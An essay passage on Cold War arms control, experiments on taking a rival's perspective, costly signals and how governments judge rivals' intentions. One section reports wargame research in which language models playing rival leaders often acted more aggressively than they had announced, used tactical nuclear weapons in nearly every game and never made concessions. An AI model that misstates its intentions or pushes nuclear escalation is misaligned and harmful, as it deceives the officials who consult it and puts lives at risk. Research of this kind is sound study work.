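Gorbachev's fear of SDI later eased, though not because Reagan reassured him. His scientific advisers Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a missile shield with much cheaper countermeasures. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, called SDI "a Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. That month Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from SDI.

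### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It eliminated the SS-20s that had alarmed Western Europe and the Pershing IIs that Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow in minutes. The treaty removed a threat that each government had worried about for years, without requiring either to agree that its own missiles had been threatening. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and the United States fewer than 900.

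Reagan had first proposed the core of this bargain in 1981. The American officials who drafted it had expected Moscow to refuse, just as Akhromeyev expected Washington to refuse abolition. Both sets of drafters were right about how the other government would respond at the time, but they did not foresee who would lead it a few years later or what he would want.

Moscow also dropped its resistance to inspection. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and the following July Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to set up seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visited missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, Soviet inspectors also kept a post outside a former missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors kept one outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The ban was easier to check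 than a limit would have been, because even one forbidden missile would have been a violation.

These checks allowed the two sides to rely partly on verification instead of trust. Shultz and Weinberger disagreed about Gorbachev, but the inspectors would count the same number of missiles whichever of them was right. Accounts differ on why Gorbachev wanted the treaty. Dodge gives much of the credit to Reagan's military programmes, which she thinks convinced Soviet leaders that they had to reform to compete. Von Hippel credits Gorbachev himself, the public movements against nuclear weapons in Europe and the United States, and Reagan's response to them.

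American pressure alone was probably not enough to win Soviet concessions. Yuri Andropov faced the same Pershing missiles and plans for SDI, and his negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and more on reviving the economy, and he was much less afraid than his predecessors that concessions would invite an attack. We cannot tell from one case how much American pressure contributed to these changes.

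### Competition after the INF Treaty

The two countries kept competing even after their leaders came to think better of each other. Cameron argues that the START treaty of 1991 followed the American idea of stability much more closely than the Soviet one. It cut the heavy land-based missiles that worried Washington and left accurate American weapons relatively unrestricted. The United States refused to include nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines in the treaty, and promised only to deploy no more than 880 of them, with no means of verification. Moscow still signed the treaty, which limited each country to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules.

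Nazarkin helped to remove the main obstacle, which was Moscow's insistence that neither country leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. He proposed that the Soviet Union instead declare that it would withdraw from START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze made this offer in September 1989, and it did not require either government to accept the other's view of missile defence.

At the same meeting, US Secretary of State James Baker invited Soviet experts to tour two SDI laboratories, without asking for a visit in return. Nazarkin went with eight scientists that December. He found the Americans welcoming and his colleagues fascinated, but the visit had no effect on Soviet policy. He also believed the Americans were trying to tempt his country into ruining itself by building its own shield. Seeing the technology had not led him to trust American motives, but he still helped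 complete the treaty.

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The first Trump administration withdrew in 2019, citing the Russian missile, and Russia left immediately afterwards. Von Hippel writes that the administration was also eager to match China's growing force of land-based missiles. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty barred Russia from having missiles that its neighbours were free to build. Longer inspections might have exposed a violation sooner, but they could not have made either government want the treaty again.

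## What do experiments show about taking a rival's point of view?

At Reykjavik, Reagan seems not to have understood why Gorbachev could not rely on his promise to share a missile shield. The usual advice in that position is to imagine how things look to the other side. Researchers have tested perspective taking on Chinese and American citizens and on students, and one has studied how well AI models predict a rival. Imagining a rival's view can change what people want to do, but not always towards peace, and it often doesn't help them understand the rival better.

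### Chinese and American citizens

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States for a 2024 article in *World Politics*. They found signs in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents, that ordinary people think in the way that produces a security dilemma.

In the experiments, taking the other country's perspective changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than co-operation. The political scientist Marika Landau-Wells (2024) writes in *Effort versus accuracy* that people who tried to see the rival's viewpoint might respond to the same action by favouring either escalation or restraint, depending on what they already believed about the rival. According to the abstract in the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai Quek*, perspective taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity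 or goals.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses surveys and experiments from the two countries, reports that perspective taking reduced support for escalation in the South China Sea. Both findings could be true. If 70 people in 100 become 10 points less willing to escalate and the other 30 become 10 points more willing, average willingness still falls by 4 points. The preprint also finds that nationalism was consistently associated with support for hawkish policies, and more strongly among people who saw the other country as hostile.

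In early 2020 and again in mid-2023, Mark Bell and Quek instead reminded people in both countries of things that might calm a security dilemma, such as trade, nuclear weapons or the difference between offensive and defensive forces. They reminded some people that the dilemma is mutual, which is close to Butterfield's point about the other man's fear. According to the University of Hong Kong, none of these reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

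### Why imagining a rival's view can increase fear

Suppose a southern official thinks the north is equally likely to be seeking security or expansion. He casually puts the chance of a northern attack this year at 5 per cent. A colleague then asks him to imagine the view from the northern ministry. He first imagines an expansionist general who sees a valley with few defenders, and puts the chance that such a general would attack at 20 per cent. He then imagines a frightened general who sees southern missiles arriving at the border and wonders whether to strike first, and puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent. His new estimate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 per cent. This is three times his first estimate, even though he now better understands how his own country frightens the north.

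The official's recommendation will depend on what he first believed about the north's motives. If he was 90 per cent sure that the north was expansionist, he would arrive at an estimate of 19 per cent, nearly all of it from northern ambition, and would probably want more missiles. An official who was 90 per cent sure that the north was frightened would arrive at 11 per cent, mostly from northern fear, and might want to move the missiles back. The exercise would make both officials more afraid but push them towards opposite policies. This could explain why prior beliefs mattered so much in the experiments in China and the United States, though people may also have become angry when they imagined a rival's claims against their own country.

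Greater fear can be justified. For example, an American official who had imagined Moscow's view well in 1983 would have worried more about war and been more careful with military exercises.

Imagining a rival's view can also make people more selfish. Abbe describes a "perspective paradox", in which competition makes it more important to understand the other side but also strengthens the biases that get in the way. Jason Pierce and colleagues found in 2013 that people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie to him, apparently because they expected him to look after himself and felt they had to do the same. In a 2021 experiment, Binghai Sun and colleagues had students in China's Zhejiang province decide how much money to send to a partner. Perspective taking increased the amount in a co-operative setting and reduced it in a competitive one. Their partners were also Chinese,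 so the effect can occur without a foreign rival.

Perspective taking can still help. Abbe cites a study in which Canadians played several rounds of an arms race against an "enemy", each trying to maximise their own gains. Those who were better at perspective taking gained more for themselves, and pairs in which both players took the other's perspective had more peaceful outcomes. Feeling for the other player was associated with personal losses and fewer peaceful outcomes. A review that combined many such studies found that perspective taking generally helped the person who did it, but helped both parties only when they saw the task as collaborative. Most participants were Western students and working adults, and few were dealing with anyone they regarded as an enemy.

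### Treaties and party loyalty

Perspective taking looks less dangerous when the question is about a treaty rather than a threat. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* (2021), Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked 4,788 Americans whether the United States should accept an international treaty. Some were asked about a treaty requiring cuts in carbon emissions, and others about one ending the development and production of tactical nuclear weapons. A randomly chosen group had to consider the treaty as the leader of China or India would before giving their own view.

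On average this raised support for the treaty only slightly, but the effect was considerably larger among Independents and moderate Republicans. Casler and Groves had expected this difference, because people with weak party loyalties change their minds more easily and Democrats tend to favour treaties already. People who rated themselves as empathetic were much more likely to support the treaties, but that may be partly because Democrats are more likely to do both.

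In a later blog post, also called *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves say that the exercise worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, and did little to make them calculate what each country wanted or could gain. So the researchers asked for perspective taking but produced something closer to sympathy. Sympathy may help a president find votes for a treaty in the Senate, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether China would keep the treaty, and it might not last beyond the first reported violation.

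### The same proposal from Moscow

In 1986 Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues at Stanford University described a nuclear disarmament plan to people they stopped in the street. The plan would halve long-range weapons at once and abolish the rest early in the next century, much as Gorbachev had proposed that January. When the researchers attributed it to Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

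Reactive devaluation is psychologists' term for thinking less of an offer because a rival has made it. Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported in 2002 that Jewish Israelis liked an actual Israeli peace proposal less when they believed Palestinians had written it.

Some of this suspicion may be reasonable. Suppose a southern official receives a draft agreement on moving radars back from the border, and thinks it equally likely to favour the north or the south. He believes that the north would offer 80 per cent of the drafts that favour the north, but only 20 per cent of those that favour the south. If he learns that this draft came from the north, he should raise his estimate that it favours the north from 50 to 80 per cent. A pedestrian who knew little about missiles was in much the same position. Two of the men who wrote Gorbachev's plan were hoping for an advantage.

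The official's reasoning overlooks the possibility that a draft could help both countries. Abbe reports that American negotiators often assume that whatever the other party gains, they must lose. Those who assumed this judged the other party's interests less accurately and asked less about them. Someone who thinks this way will see a rival's enthusiasm for a proposal as a reason to reject it, and may never find out that the rival wanted something that would have been easy to give.

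Group discussion doesn't seem to reduce reactive devaluation or other biases that make people more hawkish. In three large experiments that Kertzer and three colleagues reported in 2022, groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than others.

### Peaceful players who did not co-operate

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory of trust by having 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round game for money at Purdue University. The players did not have to judge a foreign country. A computer paired them at random and made each player either peaceful or hostile by setting what they could earn. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 if both co-operated, 67 cents for defecting while the other co-operated, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for co-operating alone, so co-operating was worthwhile if the other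 player was at least 50 per cent likely to co-operate. A hostile player earned most by exploiting a partner who co-operated.

Players knew the odds that their partner was peaceful, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. They could show good faith in a first round, usually played for lower stakes. Kydd's theory predicts that two peaceful players will always end up co-operating when the odds are one in two or two in three. But even with odds of two in three and the most favourable stakes, both players in a peaceful pair co-operated in the second round only 54 per cent of the time. When the odds were one in three, peaceful pairs failed to co-operate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at moderate stakes.

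Many of these players lost money through caution. In situations where a peaceful player would have earned more on average by co-operating in the first round, 43 per cent defected. In one such situation, they could expect to earn 65 cents by defecting and 91 by co-operating. Some may have disliked risk, but the defectors also drew different conclusions from their partners' moves. When their partner co-operated in the first round, peaceful players who had defected raised their estimate that the partner was peaceful by 19 percentage points, while those who had co-operated raised it by 25. The defectors guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time and the co-operators 79 per cent.

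The defectors were peaceful people who were too slow to believe that their partners were peaceful too. They would have earned more by assuming that their partners were like themselves. But when the chance of a peaceful partner was one in three, a peaceful player who always assumed this would have been wrong about two-thirds of partners. How readily players should have assumed similarity depended on the odds, which the experimenters supplied but governments have to estimate.

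### Imagining a view and seeking evidence of it

Most of these experiments measured what people wanted to do after taking another's perspective, not whether they had understood it correctly. Landau-Wells measured accuracy directly in a survey experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half of them rated the harm they expected from climate change or illegal immigration in nine categories, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from the worried people, and compared the results with random guessing.

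Only people who themselves thought the issue dangerous guessed better than chance. The others' wrong guesses were still closer to the truth than random ones, so they had evidently tried, but they seem to have had a mistaken picture of the worried people they were trying to understand. Agreeing about the danger mattered more than belonging to the same party, and thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help.

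These people were guessing about others in their own country, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Reagan's adviser McFarlane had a harder task in 1983, when he tried to judge whether Soviet leaders were really afraid. Landau-Wells's results suggest that trying harder to imagine their fear might not have been enough.

Studies in Abbe's review suggest that whether it helps to think about similarities or differences depends on what one is trying to judge. In one experiment, German participants compared pairs of pictures, looking for either similarities or differences, and then said where an object was in relation to a person in a photograph. Those who had looked for differences were more likely to describe its position from the person's side. In another study, American and British students overestimated how far Chinese students held collectivist values. American adults judged Chinese values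 more accurately when researchers prompted them to think about how they resembled a Chinese student. Thinking about differences may therefore help in judging what a rival can see or knows, while thinking about similarities may help in judging what a rival wants. Two small studies of unrelated tasks are weak evidence for this rule, but it fits the cases of 1962 and 1983, when the Americans mainly misjudged what Moscow knew.

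It is also unclear whether Americans are worse than Chinese people at taking another person's point of view. In one experiment, participants moved objects around a grid at the request of a partner who could not see some of the objects. At least once, 65 per cent of the Americans moved the wrong object or had to ask which one the partner meant, while only one Chinese participant did. But in a similar experiment, British and Taiwanese adults made much the same errors.

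Abbe's main remedy is to seek evidence of a rival's perspective as well as imagining it. After asking what he would want in the north's place, an official would write down what he would expect to find if his guess were wrong, such as cables linking the radar to the north's bomber bases, and then look for it. The psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley compared the two methods in 25 experiments published in 2018. Telling people to take someone's perspective did not make them better at judging that person's thoughts or feelings, but letting them talk to the person did. However, the people in those conversations had little reason to lie, and a rival government often has one.

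### Language models as rival leaders

In experiments on people, it is hard to know exactly what each side expected the other to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) recorded each side's expectations on every turn of 21 simulated nuclear crises between large language models. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose makers have since released stronger models. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

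On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through conventional fighting and limited nuclear strikes, to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, but the models were shown only verbal descriptions, not the scores. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

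| Model | Average error of forecasts | Average tendency | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted more aggression. The comparison between models is rough, because they were not all predicting the same opponents. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear posturing. That gave it 80 fairly easy forecasts out of about 280, so it was probably worse at predicting the other two models than its average suggests.

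Payne attributes some of GPT-5.2's errors to projection. Claude went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its middling escalations and 60 per cent of its most serious ones. GPT-5.2 put this down to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not control its own moves. Payne thinks that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, failed to consider that Claude was doing it on purpose. On this reading, the error closely resembles that of Kent's analysts, who could not believe that Khrushchev would take such a risk. But GPT-5.2 could not see Claude's private reasoning, and an observer with no values to project might have drawn the same conclusion from the moves alone. A model's written explanation also may not describe what produced its choice.

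The most damaging errors came instead from opponents who expected GPT-5.2 to remain restrained. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four that it played against other models. In the games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. One turn before the end of a 12-turn game that Claude was winning, Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. Late in another game, Gemini forecast a large conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad campaign of nuclear strikes, which the game's accident rule then turned into all-out war.

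This was status-quo thinking more than mirror-imaging. Claude and Gemini had learned how GPT-5.2 behaved when there was always another turn, much as Israeli intelligence had learned Egypt's plans before Sadat changed them. Both models gave too little weight to the fact that restraint now meant certain defeat. Claude noted that desperation might override its opponent's caution, but its forecast was still too low. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not entirely separate the effects of the two.

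### From students and AI models to leaders

Few people in these experiments had anything like the secret intelligence, professional advisers and sometimes years of experience with the rival that a head of government has. Surveys of the public are most directly useful for showing what voters might accept or demand, which matters to leaders even when they think differently from them. The game at Purdue shows that mistrust can persist without national hatred or any misunderstanding of the odds. Yoder and Haynes accept that leaders may reason more carefully than students, in which case reassurance would work better between governments than it did in the laboratory.

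Leaders may not differ much from the public. In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair testing the same thing on political elites and on the public, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between them. Elites can also misjudge their own public. In surveys between 2004 and 2024, Kertzer and colleagues asked 4,852 American foreign policy professionals what the American public thought. The professionals believed the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they relied on stereotypes rather than projecting their own opinions. Advisers don't reliably correct misjudgments either. In a group experiment that Kertzer and others published in 2025, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less in response to new information.

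Even so, none of the people in these studies was deciding whether to start a war. Someone who chooses escalation in a survey risks nothing, and fear of the consequences may be what makes a leader think again. Payne's language models faced no consequences either. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The models never used any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions within two weeks in October 1962.

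The models are therefore poor substitutes for leaders in the crises that matter most. Payne's games are better evidence about the AI systems officials might consult than about leaders. In earlier work that Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not properly account for differences between opponents.

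## Can a government find out what its rival wants?

A government can look for costly signals of its rival's motives instead of relying only on imagination. A costly signal is an act that a state with other motives would avoid because it would lose too much by taking it. Such signals can make a government more likely to judge its rival correctly, but they seldom make it certain. In practice, leaders have often paid more attention to their personal impressions of a rival leader, while their intelligence services counted his weapons.

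### A troop cut as evidence

Suppose the north has ten divisions on its border and announces that it will disband four of them, asking for nothing in return. The cut makes any northern government more vulnerable to a southern attack, which we can count as a loss of 2. An expansionist government also loses its chance to seize the disputed valley, which it values at 6, so it loses 8 in all. If the cut convinces the south that the north is not expansionist, the south will withdraw its missiles from the border, which is worth 5 to either kind of government. A government that wants only safety therefore gains 3 by making the cut, while an expansionist one loses 3. A southern official who sees the cut can infer that the north wants only safety.

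The cut has to be the right size. By disbanding one division, a security seeker might lose 0.5 and an expansionist 2. Both would accept that loss to be rid of the missiles, so the cut wouldn't show which kind of state had made it. By disbanding nine, even a security seeker might lose 7, and then neither would do it. Yoder and Haynes explain that pessimists call this a "Goldilocks problem" and think the right conditions for a credible signal rarely if ever occur. Kydd answered that both kinds of state suffer equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but only the expansionist gives up a conquest. In theory, therefore, some size of cut should suit only a security seeker.

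The example assumes that an expansionist who disbands four divisions gives up the valley for good. If it can re-form them within a year, it only has to wait. Suppose each year of waiting reduces the valley's value to it by 10 per cent. A year's delay then means a loss of 0.6, which brings the total loss from the cut to 2.6, and the expansionist will accept that to get rid of the missiles. It may also find the valley easier to take afterwards. Even if rebuilding took five years, the total loss would be about 4.5, and imitating a security seeker would still be worthwhile. It would no longer be worthwhile if the north had scrapped so many tanks and dismissed so many officers that rebuilding took ten years, which would raise the loss to about 5.9. A ruler who expected to die or lose office soon might refuse to wait even one year.

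A government that already trusts its rival is especially easy to fool with small acts of co-operation. In Kydd's model, an expansionist state co-operates on a small matter when it expects the other side to co-operate on the large one regardless, and then takes advantage of that co-operation.

Real signals usually shift the odds without settling the question. If the south thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the north is a security seeker, and that 60 per cent of security seekers but only 15 per cent of expansionists would make such a cut, then seeing the cut should raise its estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.09), or about 73 per cent.

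Gorbachev made a cut of this kind in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 and disband six tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe. Reagan and Shultz had already changed their minds about Soviet intentions by the middle of that year. The American intelligence agencies did not revise their view of the military balance until late 1989, after the withdrawals had begun. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) investigates why leaders and agencies respond to such different evidence.

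### What leaders and intelligence services noticed

Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how the British judged Nazi Germany between 1934 and 1939, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She recorded what evidence people cited and when they changed their minds. She did not try to say who was right, because she would first have had to establish what the German and Soviet leaders intended.

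Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler three times in September 1938. After the first meeting he wrote to his sister that, despite the hardness in Hitler's face, he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than this impression. Later that month the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, turned against the proposed settlement because Hitler was dictating terms as if he had already won a war. Chamberlain called his change of view "a horrible blow". Six months later German troops occupied Prague. The occupation carried risks for Hitler and was his first seizure of non-German land, but Chamberlain also took it as the breaking of a personal promise.

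Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe, and soon. He relied partly on Hitler's writings and on what Nazi officials, broadcasters and teachers were telling Germans. A leader who prepares his own people for war has less reason to lie to them about it than to a visiting prime minister, although the usual theory classes such messages as cheap talk, which a government can produce whatever it intends.

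Meanwhile, the heads of the British armed services were counting German divisions and aircraft. They assumed that Germany would not risk war with Britain until its military was ready. In April 1938 they estimated that the German army would not be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. The British military attaché in Berlin reasoned in much the same way, from the German army's efficiency, and predicted in November 1938 that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939. Yarhi-Milo treats the British military reports with some caution because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job.

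President Carter and his advisers saw the same Soviet actions and drew different conclusions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, became convinced in 1978 that Soviet intervention in Ethiopia was part of a larger design. That February he gave Carter a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, without mentioning Soviet weapons. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw only opportunism in Africa. When the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he called it an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Carter, who had vacillated between the two men's views, now decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist. He had met Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and thought they understood each other, and he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence.

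In those years the CIA thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic and the military agencies thought it was expansionist, but they all reasoned mainly from Soviet military strength. Their reasoning was partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet aims to estimate future Soviet forces and then used the estimates as evidence of Soviet aims.

Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over four summits, and wrote that there was a chemistry between them "very close to a friendship". He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and noticed when some of them received exit permits. Moscow gave up little by granting the permits, but it was at least responding to a specific request. The American agencies kept describing Gorbachev's diplomacy as a tactic for preserving Soviet power until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they were still warning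 of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defense secretary, never changed his mind about Soviet aims. In 1990 he wrote that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. Someone who thinks an expansionist is just as likely to make a concession as a security seeker will learn nothing about a rival's motives from one, however much the rival gives up. Weinberger may have been looking for something other than concessions, since he was still complaining in 2002 that Gorbachev was a committed Communist.

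Chamberlain and Reagan both relied on their personal impressions of a rival leader, and Reagan seems to have fared better largely because that leader was Gorbachev. We cannot tell how much Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev helped him, because Gorbachev was also destroying missiles and withdrawing from Afghanistan. Three cases are also too few to show how often personal impressions mislead. But an intelligence service that ignores such impressions may miss something too, as the American agencies did when Gorbachev changed Soviet policy before reducing the number of Soviet tanks.

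Politicians do respond to costly signals in experiments. In a 2018 study of politicians from the Israeli parliament by Kertzer, Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon, signals that used up resources and signals that limited a government's later choices both affected how resolved the government appeared. The size of the effect depended on a politician's general outlook on foreign policy rather than on military or political experience. But the experiment concerned resolve, meaning willingness to bear costs, and a frightened government may be as resolved as an ambitious one.

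### Rosato's case against trust

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Sebastian Rosato (2014) argued that great powers cannot reliably judge another state's intentions from its character or its behaviour. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), sets out the steps of the argument. He uses "intentions" to mean plans to threaten or use force. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans, and they can lie about them.

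Rosato then considers the indirect evidence. A rival's goals are hard to discover, and scholars with access to archives still disagree about whether imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Even a state known to want only security might plan to get it by destroying its rivals. Large arms cuts could be informative, but governments rarely make them, because cuts leave a state exposed and may look like weakness. Joining an institution that forbids aggression proves little when powerful members can break the rules. Past behaviour is a guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. A peaceful government may even pretend to be aggressive to frighten off attackers. Even if a government learned its rival's current plans, it could not know what the next leader would want.

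In his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato argues that rivals remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions even in supposed cases of trust, including the last years of the Cold War. This describes the American intelligence agencies well, but not Reagan. When a reporter asked him in mid-1988 whether he could declare the Cold War over, he answered, "I think right now, of course."

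Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd were among four scholars who replied to Rosato (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*). As Yoder and Haynes summarise it, their side generally argues that a very uncertain state may run less risk by co-operating than by starting a spiral with a rival that might be peaceful. In the arms-race game described earlier, the south would hold back only if it thought the chance of northern restraint was at least two-thirds. Supposing that a security-seeking north would hold back too, the troop cut would have persuaded the south to do so by raising its estimate that the north was security-seeking from 40 to 73 per cent, even though that left more than one chance in four that the north was expansionist. With inspectors to warn of northern rearmament, the threshold fell to one-third, so the south could have held back without seeing any cut.

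Governments also don't demand certainty about the intentions of most other states. A future French government could attack Britain with nuclear weapons, but Britain does not arm against France. Rosato could answer that the two countries have a common protector and a common enemy. That is true, but then a government can evidently make a reasonable guess about a state's intentions from its circumstances.

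His point about future leaders is much harder to answer. Suppose the south is 73 per cent sure today that the northern government is security-seeking, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that such a government turns expansionist. If no new evidence arrives, southern confidence should fall below two-thirds after two years, but it would stay above one-third, the level needed with inspectors, for fifteen. So an estimate of a rival's motives may be good enough for a decision that a government can soon reverse but useless for one that binds it for a generation.

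Scholars are now having a similar argument about China. In "What Does China Want?", David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan studied official Chinese statements and found that the country's aims had changed little. Several critics replied in the same journal (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall objected that counting mentions of terms such as "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks that country. The critics also argue that even if China's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities. If so, someone who read its motives correctly fifteen years ago could still be wrong about its plans today.

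### Techniques that researchers have tested

The foreword to *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), a collection of essays for American defence and intelligence officials, said that everyone considered intent essential but no coherent body of research addressed it. Researchers have since tested several techniques for judging a rival, mostly on short exercises with known answers.

Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses for the CIA. An analyst lists the plausible explanations, uses a table to compare the evidence with each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Such a table would have shown that the Soviet call-up of reservists in 1984 fitted both fear and a planned attack. The method should stop analysts from treating evidence that fits every explanation as support for their favourite.

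Tests of the method have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation only among people with no professional experience of analysis. In 2018 David Mandel and two colleagues compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. A simple statistical correction helped far more. When the researchers made each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent.

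Red teams are groups assigned to think like a government's rival or to attack the government's own plans. Abbe recommends reviving the US Army's training in this, along with "premortems", in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. Experiments by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong suggest that a red team's method matters a good deal. In 2011 they described nine real conflicts, few of them between governments, and asked people to predict the decisions by thinking about each party's role. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the roles and negotiated reached the actual decision 60 per cent of the time. Acting may help because each player has to respond to what the others do, which is difficult to imagine alone.

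A red team can also go wrong because of its members. Team B, the outside group of 1976, was close to being a red team. Its members already held strong views on American policy, and it misjudged whether Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war. But an official who argues the opposite case only because a superior told him to may not persuade anyone. In experiments Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate.

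Regional expertise is a more obvious remedy, since someone who knows a country's history should be better at guessing how its leaders rank their aims. Abbe recommends language training, study abroad and hiring people from bicultural backgrounds, and points out that the United States built up this kind of knowledge for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and then let it lapse. But Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, found that specialists forecast events in their own field little better than well-informed outsiders. Living among a rival's officials may also win an observer over. Vansittart defended his warnings by saying he knew the Germans better than the military did, but Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, met them constantly and wrote six days before the occupation of Prague that Hitler was as likely to keep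 his word as any other foreign statesman. A colleague in London thought Henderson had been "completely bewitched by his German friends".

Leaders usually discuss such judgements with advisers. In the 2025 group experiment described earlier, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less. Kertzer and his co-authors conclude that in small groups first impressions may matter more than any later signal, costly or not. If so, a troop cut that would persuade a president judging it alone might fail to persuade the president's national security council. The groups may have been at least as accurate as the individuals, since a high first estimate may be correct and some signals deserve little weight.

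In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer said that discussion with advisers was unlikely to make Putin less willing to take further risks in Ukraine. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, however, volunteers in teams predicted world events more accurately than volunteers working alone. The volunteers gave probabilities for events that the organisers could soon check, and received regular scores, whereas a cabinet may never learn whether it judged a rival's resolve correctly. A government could make some use of both findings by having advisers write down their estimates separately before they meet. Mandel's analysts did best when the researchers averaged their independent judgements.

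### Remedies that rest on experience

Unofficial dialogues bring together scientists, retired officers and former diplomats from rival countries. Participants can explain what frightens their governments without committing anyone to a policy, and they can ask questions that an ambassador could not. Conversation helped in the experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, but no one has run a comparable trial with rival states, and it would be hard to do. Governments tend to permit more contact when relations are already improving, so an improvement after a dialogue is weak evidence that the dialogue caused it.

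Officials also have to believe what they hear. Andropov's warning to Harriman in 1983 did not stop American intelligence from playing down Soviet fears the next year. The participants may also be misinformed. A Soviet biologist could have sincerely told an American colleague that his institute made vaccines, unaware that it was part of a weapons program.

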